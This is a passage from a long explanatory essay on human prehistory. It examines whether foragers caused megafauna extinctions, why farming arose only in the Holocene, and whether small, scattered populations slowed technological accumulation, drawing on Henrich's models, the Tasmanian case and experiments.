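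Large island animals survived the end of the ice age and died out much later, about 3,000 years ago in New Caledonia and 600 years ago in New Zealand. These cases show that people can wipe out large animals, but the settlers of both places already grew crops, so they don't show whether foragers could do the same.

People were probably the main cause of the extinctions in Australia and the Americas, and climate may have contributed more in northern Eurasia. The case is less certain for Australia than for the Americas, because nobody has found an Australian site where people killed the extinct animals. The Sandom, Bergman and Svenning studies are also not fully independent evidence, because Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of all three.

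Even if people caused the extinctions, the losses may give an exaggerated picture of human power, because foragers had much less power over animals that were used to them. Large animals mostly survived in Africa, where *Homo sapiens* had hunted them for longest. African animals may have adapted to human hunters over a very long time, while those in Australia and the Americas had never met any. Alternatively, the most vulnerable African species may have already died out under pressure from earlier humans.

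Causing an extinction doesn't always require great intelligence. Thylacines, Tasmanian devils and a flightless bird disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced the dingo. Humans, however, hunted much larger animals, including mammoths. Adults of many of the largest species probably had no predators until people came with spears, traps and fire, and no other predator is known to have had such an effect on several continents.

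### Numbers and weight

Estimates of the human population just before farming are around a few million. *Circling the drain* gives about 4 million people 11,000 years ago, and BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* gives 6 million, a figure from a 1984 estimate. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* used a model trained on the population densities of hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists had described to predict that the whole planet would hold 6.1 million hunter-gatherers, give or take 2 million. More than 8 billion people are alive today, over a thousand times as many.

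Foragers were especially sparse in places with short growing seasons. Zhu (2021) attributes this to diet, because people in such places eat more meat, and land supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters.

The contrast is even greater by weight. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimate that all living people together weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million. All wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, so people outweigh them by about 20 to 1, and people and livestock combined outweigh them by about 50 to 1.

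Greenspoon and colleagues' figure for humans works out at just under 50 kilograms per person, including children, so 6 million foragers would have weighed about 0.3 million tonnes. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, cite an estimate that wild land mammals contained 0.02 billion tonnes of carbon before the great extinctions. Carbon makes up about 15 per cent of a mammal's weight, so these animals weighed about 130 million tonnes. The foragers would have weighed roughly 0.2 per cent as much, and only 1.5 per cent as much as the wild land mammals left today.

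The figure for the animals is very uncertain. Bar-On and colleagues warn that biomass from before human influence is very hard to estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that people who cite the number tend to ignore this warning. Bergman and colleagues' main estimate is 0.03 billion tonnes of carbon, but an alternative based on historical counts of bison and elephants gives 3 billion. The alternative is hard to believe because all animals alive today, including insects and fish, contain only about 2 billion. Any figure above the main estimate would make the foragers' share even smaller.

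Humans became dominant by weight late. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domestic mammals combined. Wild marine mammals have since declined by about 70 per cent, to the 40 million tonnes that Greenspoon and colleagues estimate, so they must have weighed about 130 million tonnes in the 1850s. That leaves about 70 million tonnes of wild mammals on land, where people and their domestic mammals already weighed nearly three times as much. They must have first outweighed wild land mammals at some point after farming began.

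Total weight is a better measure of abundance than of power. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that termites and a single species of Antarctic krill each weigh nearly as much as humanity, but neither controls what happens to large animals. The weight of livestock, however, does show a kind of power that foragers lacked, because people choose how many cattle and pigs there are.

### Land

Foragers had spread over most of the land by the time farming began. In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) combined maps of population and land use with data on today's wildlife, and concluded that people already lived in and used nearly three quarters of the land 12,000 years ago. All societies by then altered their surroundings to some degree, for instance by burning vegetation, hunting or spreading useful plants. Erle Ellis told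 his university, UMBC, that untouched areas were "almost as rare 12,000 years ago as they are today".

Using land is a weak test of dominance. If 6 million people were spread over three quarters of the ice-free land, each had about 16 square kilometres. Even a population that sparse could have had a real effect, because fire can change a large area with little labour. But counting both a hunting ground and a wheat field as used land hides most of the difference between them. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began, largely because people cleared land.

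The maps begin 12,000 years ago, so they can't show when this influence started. Hallett and colleagues cite evidence of widespread burning in Africa around the time people moved into new habitats there. *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* attributes landscape changes from more than 100,000 years ago to another human species. Altering land on a small scale is therefore neither recent nor unique to *Homo sapiens*.

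### Where to stop the count

The next table shows the delay to each possible end point from three starting dates: the age of the Jebel Irhoud fossils, the point when innovations began to accumulate, and the latest plausible date for the modern brain.

| End point | Years ago | Delay from 300,000 | Delay from 100,000 | Delay from 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range of African habitats | 70,000 | 230,000 | 30,000 | None |
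| Extinctions in Australasia | 60,000 to 40,000 | 240,000 to 260,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 0 to 10,000 |
| Extinctions under way in the Americas | 15,000 | 285,000 | 85,000 | 35,000 |
| People using most of the land | 12,000 or earlier | Up to 288,000 | Up to 88,000 | Up to 38,000 |
| People and domestic mammals matching all wild mammals by weight | About 170 | Nearly 300,000 | Nearly 100,000 | Nearly 50,000 |

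The delay from the Jebel Irhoud fossils to any clear sign of unusual human power is at least 230,000 years, so choosing an earlier end point shortens it by less than a quarter. The end point matters far more if we start counting 50,000 years ago. The delay is then at most 10,000 years if it ends with the Australian extinctions, but nearly 50,000 if the end point is based on the weight of mammals.

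Extinctions are the most relevant of these measures to the argument from dominance, which is about one species deciding whether another survives. If the Australian extinctions count, the delay ended at least 28,000 years before the first farms, and the claim that people gained such power only with farming or industry is false. The claim is easier to defend if power means control, because foragers could exterminate a species but bred and kept only dogs.

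## Why did farming begin only about 12,000 years ago?

Farming probably began about 12,000 years ago because the climate had become steady enough for people to depend on crops. This explains well why people didn't farm during the last ice age, but less well why they didn't farm during an earlier warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. It also can't explain why industry came more than 11,000 years after the first farms.

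### The separate origins

Peoples whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier began farming without contact with one another. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the main centres were independent, since each started with its own local plants and had no farming neighbours at the time. In eastern North America, for example, people grew sunflowers and a local squash for about 4,000 years before maize arrived from Mexico.

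Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, list these dates for the first domesticated crops and the first states:

| Region | First crops | First crops (years ago) | First state (years ago) | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley | 11,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Northern Peru | Arrowroot | 10,000 | 2,200 | 7,800 |
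| Mexico | Squash | 9,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 |
| China | Millet, rice | 8,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 |
| Highland New Guinea | Yam, banana, taro | Over 7,000 | None before colonisation | – |
| West Africa (Sahel) | Sorghum | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| South India | Millet | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| Eastern United States | Squash, sunflower | 5,000 | None before colonisation | – |

Researchers are still revising some of these dates. *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese millet had begun to change under cultivation by 6,500 years ago, and rice around 6,000 years ago. The list may also be incomplete. Richerson and colleagues treated Amazonia as a doubtful case, but *Direct archaeological evidence for Southwestern Amazonia as an early plant domestication …* (Watling, Shock and colleagues, 2018) reports manioc, squash and beans from deposits there between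 9,000 and 5,000 years old. All the known centres still date from the past 12,000 years, and the oldest and youngest in the table are only about 6,500 years apart.

In May 2026 David Reich described the wait for farming to Dwarkesh Patel as "a very long fuse". He put it at 40,000 to 60,000 years from when the shared ancestors of nearly everyone alive split up, or 300,000 years from the oldest splits. The shared ancestors must already have had the abilities farming requires, since their descendants developed it separately in Asia, Africa and the Americas.

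Reich asks every expert he meets why farming began so late. They tell him that the present climate is unusually stable compared with the past two million years, which surprises him so much that he calls it "unbelievable". Patel also found this explanation hard to accept, because maize and wheat come from such different environments. He asked whether earlier farmers might have existed and disappeared without trace. Reich thought archaeologists would have found them, and gave the example of Teotihuacan in Mexico, a huge city whose builders had no metal tools. His example is a good reason to think archaeologists would have found cities, but they could much more easily have missed a few garden plots.

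### Why the ice age was bad for farmers

Richerson and his co-authors argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory afterwards. Their evidence for the first claim comes largely from ice cores. Snow on Greenland builds up in layers. The proportion of heavy oxygen in a layer indicates the temperature when the snow fell, and the calcium indicates how much dust was blowing off dry land.

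Researchers can detect events lasting little more than a decade in Greenland's GRIP ice core, even in ice 80,000 years old. During the last ice age, temperatures rose and fell sharply over centuries and millennia, with spikes of warmth or cold that lasted only a decade or two. The swings in the Holocene are far smaller. The real contrast is probably greater than the core shows, because pressure thins the older layers, which blurs the quickest changes.

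Greenland is far from where farming began, but cores from other places also show large climate swings. Off southern California, sea temperature varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. The Arabian Sea monsoon and the vegetation around an Italian lake changed in step with Greenland's climate.

Unsteady weather would have hurt farmers much more than foragers, because foragers can eat whichever plants are doing well, whereas farmers have already committed themselves to a few. Even today, bad weather destroys perhaps 10 per cent of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues estimate that if the difference in variability between ice-age and modern weather was as large elsewhere as it was in Greenland, ice-age farmers would have had crippling losses in more years than not. A granary can feed people through a winter but not through several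 bad years in a row.

People also needed time to learn to farm. They had to find plants that made up a balanced diet, remove toxins from some of them and reorganise their working year. In south-west Asia, one of the fastest cases, people took about 4,000 years to go from hunting and light gathering to living in farming villages. The argument therefore holds only if people learned slowly compared with the swings in climate but quickly compared with the ice age as a whole. The Holocene record supports both conditions, since learning to farm usually took several thousand years and the ice age lasted tens of thousands.

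Another obstacle was a shortage of carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Fossil leaves from the ice age have more pores, which let in more of the gas but also let out more water, and much of the world was already dry. Plants and soil held 33 per cent less carbon at the coldest point than in the Holocene according to one climate model, and 60 per cent less according to another. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the shortage was worldwide. But maize concentrates the gas in its leaves and would have suffered much less than wheat, so the shortage only partly answers Patel.

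Richerson and colleagues don't claim to know which of these obstacles mattered most, but one episode provides a clue. The Natufians, foragers of the eastern Mediterranean, settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley during a warm spell between 14,500 and 12,900 years ago. Ice-age conditions then returned for about 1,200 years, during the Younger Dryas, and the Natufians went back to moving around. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so cold, drought or instability must have caused the change, rather than a shortage of carbon dioxide.

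Some archaeologists think instead that hardship in the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to plant crops. But the last ice age had about 15 similar swings, none of which led to farming. Bowles and Choi add that domesticated crops appear at every centre only after conditions had improved. They acknowledge that people may have cultivated wild plants for some centuries before that, so in a few cases cultivation could have started during the cold.

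### Why farming spread

In the second half of the argument, competition between groups spreads farming from the few places where it was invented to most of the world. A group that gets more food from its land can support more people. It then needs more land, and its neighbours must sell their land, join the group, leave or fight at a disadvantage. Farmers also hunt, which leaves less game for people who live by hunting. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet because each step makes it harder for anyone to go back.

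Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early farming Europe could provide more than two thirds of a family's calories. Foragers of the kind that probably lived in the late Pleistocene used about 6,000 hectares per family. Farming reached Europe's Atlantic coast about 4,000 years after it began in south-west Asia.

"Compulsory" is still a strong word, because the ratchet worked over millennia and had many local exceptions. Australia and much of western North America had no farming until Europeans arrived. In *Is farming the root of civilisation?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2013), the archaeologist Graeme Barker describes foragers and farmers living side by side for centuries along Europe's Atlantic coast. He also thinks people in Borneo may have resisted rice for thousands of years.

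### The previous warm period

The climate explanation can be tested against earlier warm periods. If a warm, stable climate was all people needed to start farming, they should have started during the previous warm, stable period.

The last interglacial lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* then lived in Africa and, according to doc.surf's *Last Interglacial*, at Skhul and Qafzeh in western Asia. The air held more carbon dioxide than in the Holocene, and levels stayed high for about 20,000 years after the warmest point. Yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming from this period, or even of the tools that people later used to process large amounts of seed.

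One possible reply is that the earlier warmth was less steady. An Antarctic core shows each of the four warm periods before the Holocene as a short, sharp peak, unlike the Holocene's long plateau. The Greenland core also shows a more variable climate, but a second core drilled nearby does not match it, and moving ice may have disturbed the oldest layers of both. Other records suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. If so, people had 10,000 years of stable climate without taking up farming, whereas farming began in all eight centres in the table within 7,000 years of the start of the Holocene. The reply therefore depends on the climate records, which conflicted in 2001.

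Richerson and colleagues prefer to say that people of that time were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of farming. The claim about cognition now looks weak, because all living peoples can farm and some of their ancestors had begun to separate before this warm period. The claim about culture is more convincing, because the Natufians inherited ways of harvesting and grinding wild seeds that nobody seems to have had 120,000 years ago. But if people lacked the knowledge to farm even in a good climate, then climate was not the only obstacle and can't explain the earliest part of the delay.

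Chance could also explain why farming did not begin during the earlier warm period. Of the eight centres in the table, only south-west Asia and the Sahel lie in regions where *Homo sapiens* lived at that time, and farming in the Sahel began more than 6,000 years into the Holocene. Even at the Holocene's pace, farming might have been expected to begin independently only once or twice, so it would not be very surprising if it never began, especially since people occupied fewer habitats then than they did later.

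People did not farm during the earlier warm period, which is evidence that climate was not the whole explanation. The last ice age could still have prevented people from farming once they had learned enough to try.

### Too many people, or too few animals

An older theory, which the archaeologist Mark Cohen set out in 1977, is that human numbers rose slowly until foraging could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues tested it with the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

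dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here *N* is the number of people, *K* is the number that the land can support and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. Let *p* stand for *N/K*, so that a value near 1 means the land is nearly full. The time taken to go from *p₀* to *p* is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))]

If a population starts at 1 per cent of the number its food supply can support and can grow by up to 1 per cent a year, it reaches 99 per cent of that limit in about 920 years. At that rate, 10,000 people would fill the Old World at one person per square kilometre in about 1,400 years. Growing populations run short of food within a millennium or two, so slow population growth can't explain a wait of 40,000 years. The burial evidence doesn't fit Cohen's theory either. Bowles and Choi cite an analysis of ages at death which suggests that the population of the eastern Mediterranean had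 been level or falling for almost 800 years before farming began there.

The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* proposes instead that people turned to crops because large game had become scarce. It accepts that the warmer, steadier climate made farming easier, but questions whether farming had been impossible everywhere before then. The order of events fits some of the Americas, but not Australia, where most of the large animals had disappeared by 40,000 years ago and nobody took up farming, or the Sahel, where people took up farming even though Africa kept most of its large animals.

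### Stronger seasons

In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), the economist Andrea Matranga agrees that climate was the trigger but thinks the important change was in the seasons. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit made northern summers and winters more different from each other, and by 12,000 years ago the seasonal contrast in northern sunlight was the greatest in 50,000 years. Unlike a freak drought, winter comes every year, so people can prepare for it by storing food. They then have to stay near their stores, and people who live in one place all year can more easily learn to grow plants.

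His model has a band of foragers with a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July but 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is the benefit of being able to move. A band that moves gets the best of both places. A band that settles on the hill and stores food eats 1 unit in each season. Matranga assumes that people dislike hunger more than they enjoy plenty, which he represents by adding the logarithms of the two amounts. Settling is then better when:

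(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ is 0.2 and seasons are mild (σ = 0.3), a moving band eats 1.3 units of food in the good season and 0.9 in winter, and it does better to keep moving. If seasons are strong (σ = 0.8), it eats 1.8 units and 0.4. That is 10 per cent more food over the year than settlers get, but the band nearly starves every winter, so it does better to settle.

This would explain why people accepted a way of life that left them shorter. When a child starves and then recovers, its long bones can form thin layers called Harris lines. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 11 of these lines each. The first farmers there were about three centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines.

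Matranga also compared climate simulations with the dates when farming began around the world. In his preferred analysis, places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C greater adopted farming about 1,500 years earlier. The evidence on the invention of farming is more limited, since he has only seven cases. Some of these don't follow the expected order of settling first and farming later. In Mexico and eastern North America, people began growing crops before they settled down.

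Matranga compares seasonality only with the previous 50,000 years, but the orbital cycles repeat, so seasons had also been strong before that. His theory, too, must explain why people didn't start farming then.

### Who owns the harvest?

Bowles and Choi think that foragers knew how plants grow but had little reason to plant them. Most foragers share large amounts of food, so someone who spent months tending a field would see the rest of the camp eat the harvest. Private property solves this problem, but one person can't introduce it alone, because a claim to a field is useless unless neighbours respect it.

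In one model, the choice between foraging and farming is a game in which each person does best by following the prevailing custom. Foraging with sharing and farming with private property are both stable, so a group can keep sharing for a very long time even if another arrangement is possible. The model fits the finding that few societies rely about equally on farming and foraging. Among 870 small-scale societies, almost half got at least 85 per cent of their food from one source, either farming or the wild, and only 21 per cent were near an even split.

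Farming also seems to have produced less food per hour of work than foraging at first. Using data on 15 crops grown by simple methods and five foraging peoples, Bowles found that an hour of farming produced only 63 per cent as many calories as an hour of foraging. The gap may have been wider when farming began, because the foragers in the sample were recent and many had lost their best land.

Property helps to explain why farming began in so few places, including why Australians didn't farm land that suits several major crops, but it doesn't explain when farming began. Bowles and Choi attribute the timing to the calmer climate after 11,700 years ago, which let more foragers settle beside rich sources of food and claim houses and stores as their own.

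### An early experiment

People tried some farming techniques long before the Holocene. About 23,000 years ago, near the coldest point of the ice age, a group lived year-round at Ohalo II on the shore of the Sea of Galilee. The lake rose soon after they left and sealed the site in mud. In *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (2015), Snir, Nadel and colleagues examined about 150,000 plant remains from the site.

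The plant remains at Ohalo II included wild wheat and barley, along with more than 15,000 seeds from 13 species that are now common weeds, mostly in cultivated fields. The people there also cut cereals with flint sickles. Ripe ears of wild cereals fall apart and leave smooth scars, while those of domesticated cereals hold together and leave rough ones. Archaeologists usually treat it as a sign of domestication when more than 10 per cent of the scars are rough. At Ohalo II, the proportion was 36 per cent for barley and 25 per cent for wheat.

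Snir and colleagues infer that people planted small plots, but they don't claim that the crops were domesticated, and they find no evidence that anyone continued the practice. The weeds, scars and sickles together make a fairly good case for planting, though the seeds could have come from wild stands that people had disturbed. Barker found that about 50,000 years ago, people at Niah Cave in Borneo burned clearings in the forest, which encouraged edible tubers to grow, and stored toxic plants in ash to make them safe.

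Ohalo II is evidence against the claim that farming was impossible in the ice age, at least if growing a few rows of barley counts as farming. It is what one would expect if people could start farming but couldn't keep it up. The evidence survived only because the lake rose, so other experiments could easily have left no trace, which also weakens Reich's reply to Patel.

### How much of the delay climate explains

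All the known centres where farming began date from the past 12,000 years, so something must have changed across the world. Climate is the best candidate, and Matranga, Bowles and Choi all build their explanations on it. Gillis and colleagues argue that no "single-lever" explanation can cover origins as varied as those in deserts, mountains and tropical forests. They are probably right about why a particular people began to grow a particular plant, but such local causes don't explain why farming began everywhere within the same period.

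Climate could explain nearly all of the delay before farming if the delay is counted from between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, because those 38,000 to 88,000 years all fall after the previous warm period. Counted from the Jebel Irhoud fossils, the delay is 288,000 years and includes at least two earlier warm periods, so climate alone can't explain it. The other cause was most likely a lack of accumulated knowledge or too few people in too few places.

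The ice age limited only some kinds of human power over the environment. During it, people settled Australia and probably exterminated most of its largest animals.

The ice age also cannot explain the delays after it ended, when the climate was favourable. States, where they arose, came between 1,800 and 7,800 years after the first crops. Industry came more than 11,000 years after the first crops in south-west Asia, a delay equal to more than a fifth of the past 50,000 years. Richerson and colleagues list other things that slowed people down in the Holocene, including epidemics, crops that were hard to improve, customs that hindered change and distances that kept inventions from spreading.

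## Did small, scattered populations keep technology from building up?

Small, scattered populations probably slowed the growth of technology. But the evidence is weaker for foragers than for farmers, and for most of the delay everyone was a forager. The idea is that people kept inventing useful things and losing them, because the few who knew each skill could die without passing it on well. Climate can't explain why nobody seems to have had the skills for farming in the warm period 120,000 years ago, but this loss of skills could.

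The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population whose connected members invent, copy and store knowledge together. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human cleverness comes less from individual brainpower than from sharing information over generations. Most inventions combine ideas already in circulation, so the same person will seem more creative in a larger population. A larger population is also less likely to lose a rare skill by chance.

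### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how many people it takes to keep a skill from being lost. He modeled one skill at a time, such as making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck, error or experiment.

Three quantities determine whether technology builds up. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. The loss in copying, α, is the gap between the best person's skill and the level that copiers most often reach, and it is large for skills that are hard to learn by watching. The spread, β, is how much copiers' results vary.

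Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. In this distribution, the best of *N* people is expected to exceed the average by β ln *N*. Copiers fall short of the best person by α − βε on average, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the best person's lead minus the loss in copying:

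Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

If the result is positive, the skill improves. If it is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero gives the number of learners at which skill holds steady:

N = exp(α/β − ε)

For a skill with α/β = 7, this is exp(6.423), or about 620 people. For a harder skill with α/β = 8, it is exp(7.423), or about 1,670. Each further increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number by about 2.7. The last two columns of the table show the change in average skill per generation when β is 1.

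| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 620 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving at the easiest of these skills but starts to lose the one of middle difficulty. This happens even though nobody has become less intelligent, and even if people remember that a better method exists. Someone may repeatedly reinvent that method, but too few people are skilled enough to pass it on.

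Variation between copiers helps because the best of a varied group is further ahead of the average. Intelligence matters too, although Henrich assumes it is the same everywhere. In this model, better learning can make up for a much smaller population. If people learned well enough to reduce α/β from 8 to 7, they could maintain a skill with 620 learners instead of 1,670.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich puts the number of learners at about 1,000, leaving out children and assuming men and women learned different skills. Leaving out older people too, since they were unlikely to take up anything new, lowers the estimate to 800.

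The Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians had once made more kinds. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished from Tasmanian sites shortly before that, and the idea of eating fish disgusted the islanders whom Europeans met. Tasmanian stone tools, however, gradually improved, which fits the model's prediction that easier skills survive.

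Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians stopped doing things that weren't worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on similar animals in a similar or harsher climate. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes with paddles. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. Among 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools for getting food.

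Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only tools the islanders are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and learned a large stock of songs and stories, all of which were harder than making a bone point. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

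If Vaesen and colleagues are right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich had suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so losing the tools may have been part of a larger loss. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They left the detailed argument about Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

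That may be true of the theory, but it makes Tasmania rather thin evidence that small populations lose technology. The islanders gave up at least one kind of tool. They may never have had most of the others, and the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals, as Henrich acknowledges. Failing to develop a tool also fits his model, but it fits other explanations just as well.

### Pacific islands and farming societies

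Islands are a good place to test the theory because the sea limits contact, which makes it easier to tell who could learn from whom. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of 10 Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. It measured complexity by counting working parts, so a stick for prying shellfish off a reef scored one and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with fewer people had fewer and simpler tools.

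A sample of 10 is small, and one of the societies, Hawaii, had 275,000 people. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of a food shortage did not explain the pattern. The result is somewhat more credible because Mark Collard is also one of the theory's main critics.

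Larger societies also have more specialists, and neither study took this into account. A full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques by practising more, even with few other smiths to copy. Henrich and colleagues accept that specialisation matters, but argue that it arises partly because large, connected populations have accumulated more knowledge than one person can learn.

### Simulated populations

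Henrich's equation treats a population as a single pool of learners, but foragers lived in many small groups that met occasionally. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) simulated this more realistic arrangement in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*. Children learned first from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult, and some people moved between groups. Everyone started with a skill level of 10. The team ran each simulation 100 times, for 100 generations each time.

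In the simulations, adding more groups beyond about 50 made little difference to average skill. The density of groups and the movement between them mattered much more. In one simulation, groups were ten times as dense in one half of the world as in the other, and skill stayed higher in the crowded half even though people could cross between halves. In another, density was the same everywhere but people in one half moved ten times as far, and they became more skilled than people in the other half. Moving around brings learners into contact with more people, so it has the same effect as living in a larger group.

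Powell and colleagues use this to explain an odd pattern in the African record. Ornaments, engraved ochre and finely made bone tools appear at scattered sites between about 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, largely disappear between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and become common only from about 40,000 years ago. A fall in population density could explain why people started making these objects, stopped and started again, which a late change in the brain can't easily explain. The team's genetic estimates suggest that when such objects became common in Europe, 45,000 years ago, it was about as densely populated as Africa had been when they first appeared there.

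The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but it is less certain that real population changes fit the dates. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates in which African populations were shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, just as the new behaviour appeared, and Europe's population was at a low when its transition began. They also cite research by Richard Klein and others that found no link between population size and complex behaviour in South Africa. Klein has his own reasons to doubt the population theory, since he favours a late mutation as the explanation, but nobody has good enough estimates of ancient population density to settle the matter.

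### Laboratory groups

Experiments avoid the problem of counting ancient people. Derex and colleagues (2013), whose work Henrich and colleagues describe, showed groups of volunteers how to make a simple tool that earned a small reward and a complex tool that earned a large one. Small groups were much more likely than large groups to lose the ability to make the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. The volunteers could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. They didn't always choose the best person, so the effect doesn't depend on the perfect judgement that Henrich assumes in his equation.

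*Complexity and technological evolution* points out that this experiment tested the ability to keep a complex technology, not to invent one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the losses in Henrich's model than for the gains. Other teams have tested improvement with tasks such as tying knots, and Henrich and colleagues report that larger groups usually did better.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an exception, an experiment in which volunteers made paper planes and could learn from one, two or four earlier planes. When volunteers had only one plane to learn from, their planes flew further over successive generations, but no further than those of people who worked alone. When they had two or four, their planes didn't improve, even though some of the available designs were better. An exploratory analysis suggested that volunteers had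 too much to remember and couldn't copy the good designs selectively.

Too much contact can also limit a population's technology. Henrich and Muthukrishna explain that when everyone is closely connected, a mediocre solution can spread and improve so quickly that nobody persists with an alternative that would eventually have been better. Partly separate groups can develop several solutions and compare them later. Too much contact was hardly the main problem for Pleistocene foragers.

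A laboratory group also works for only hours, on a task the experimenters designed. The experiments make it plausible that small groups lose skills, but they can't show how often this happened over tens of thousands of years.

### The dispute over foragers

Vaesen and colleagues' strongest evidence against the population-size explanation comes from real toolkits. They found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of toolkit complexity. Only Kline and Boyd's study of Pacific islands and Collard and colleagues' study of food-producing societies supported population size as a cause. Of the other six, four linked complexity only to environmental risk and one linked it to risk and mobility.

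The environmental explanation is that people make more specialised and elaborate tools where food is unreliable, because missing an animal there can be disastrous. *Tool use as adaptation* describes one supporting study of foragers in North America between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) goes further and states that all the data on foragers' tools support this explanation over Henrich's.

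In their reply, Henrich and colleagues argue that the studies that found no effect of population size measured the wrong populations. Their theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which can be far larger than a single community. The North American sample treats nine groups of Shoshone as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. In northern California, several peoples in the sample even used the same shell money. Looking for an effect of population size in this sample is a bit like comparing how many kinds of tools people have in different American cities.

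The population figures are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues checked the figures for 15 Californian peoples against an older survey, and only one matched. The figure for the North Foothills Yokuts was 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other. Errors of this size would hide a real effect. Several of the negative studies also share much of their data, so they are not six independent results.

These are good reasons to discount the negative results, but they aren't evidence for the theory. They also make it harder to test, because its defenders can answer almost any negative result from a continent by saying that people learned from a larger population than the one measured. Showing that the theory holds for foragers would require measuring contact between groups directly and finding that it predicts their tools.

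The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which foragers learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no effect if everyone learned only from a parent of the same sex. Henrich and colleagues answer that people start with their parents and later learn from anyone who is clearly better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.

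Henrich's original paper allows for this. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, he gives the change in skill as:

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

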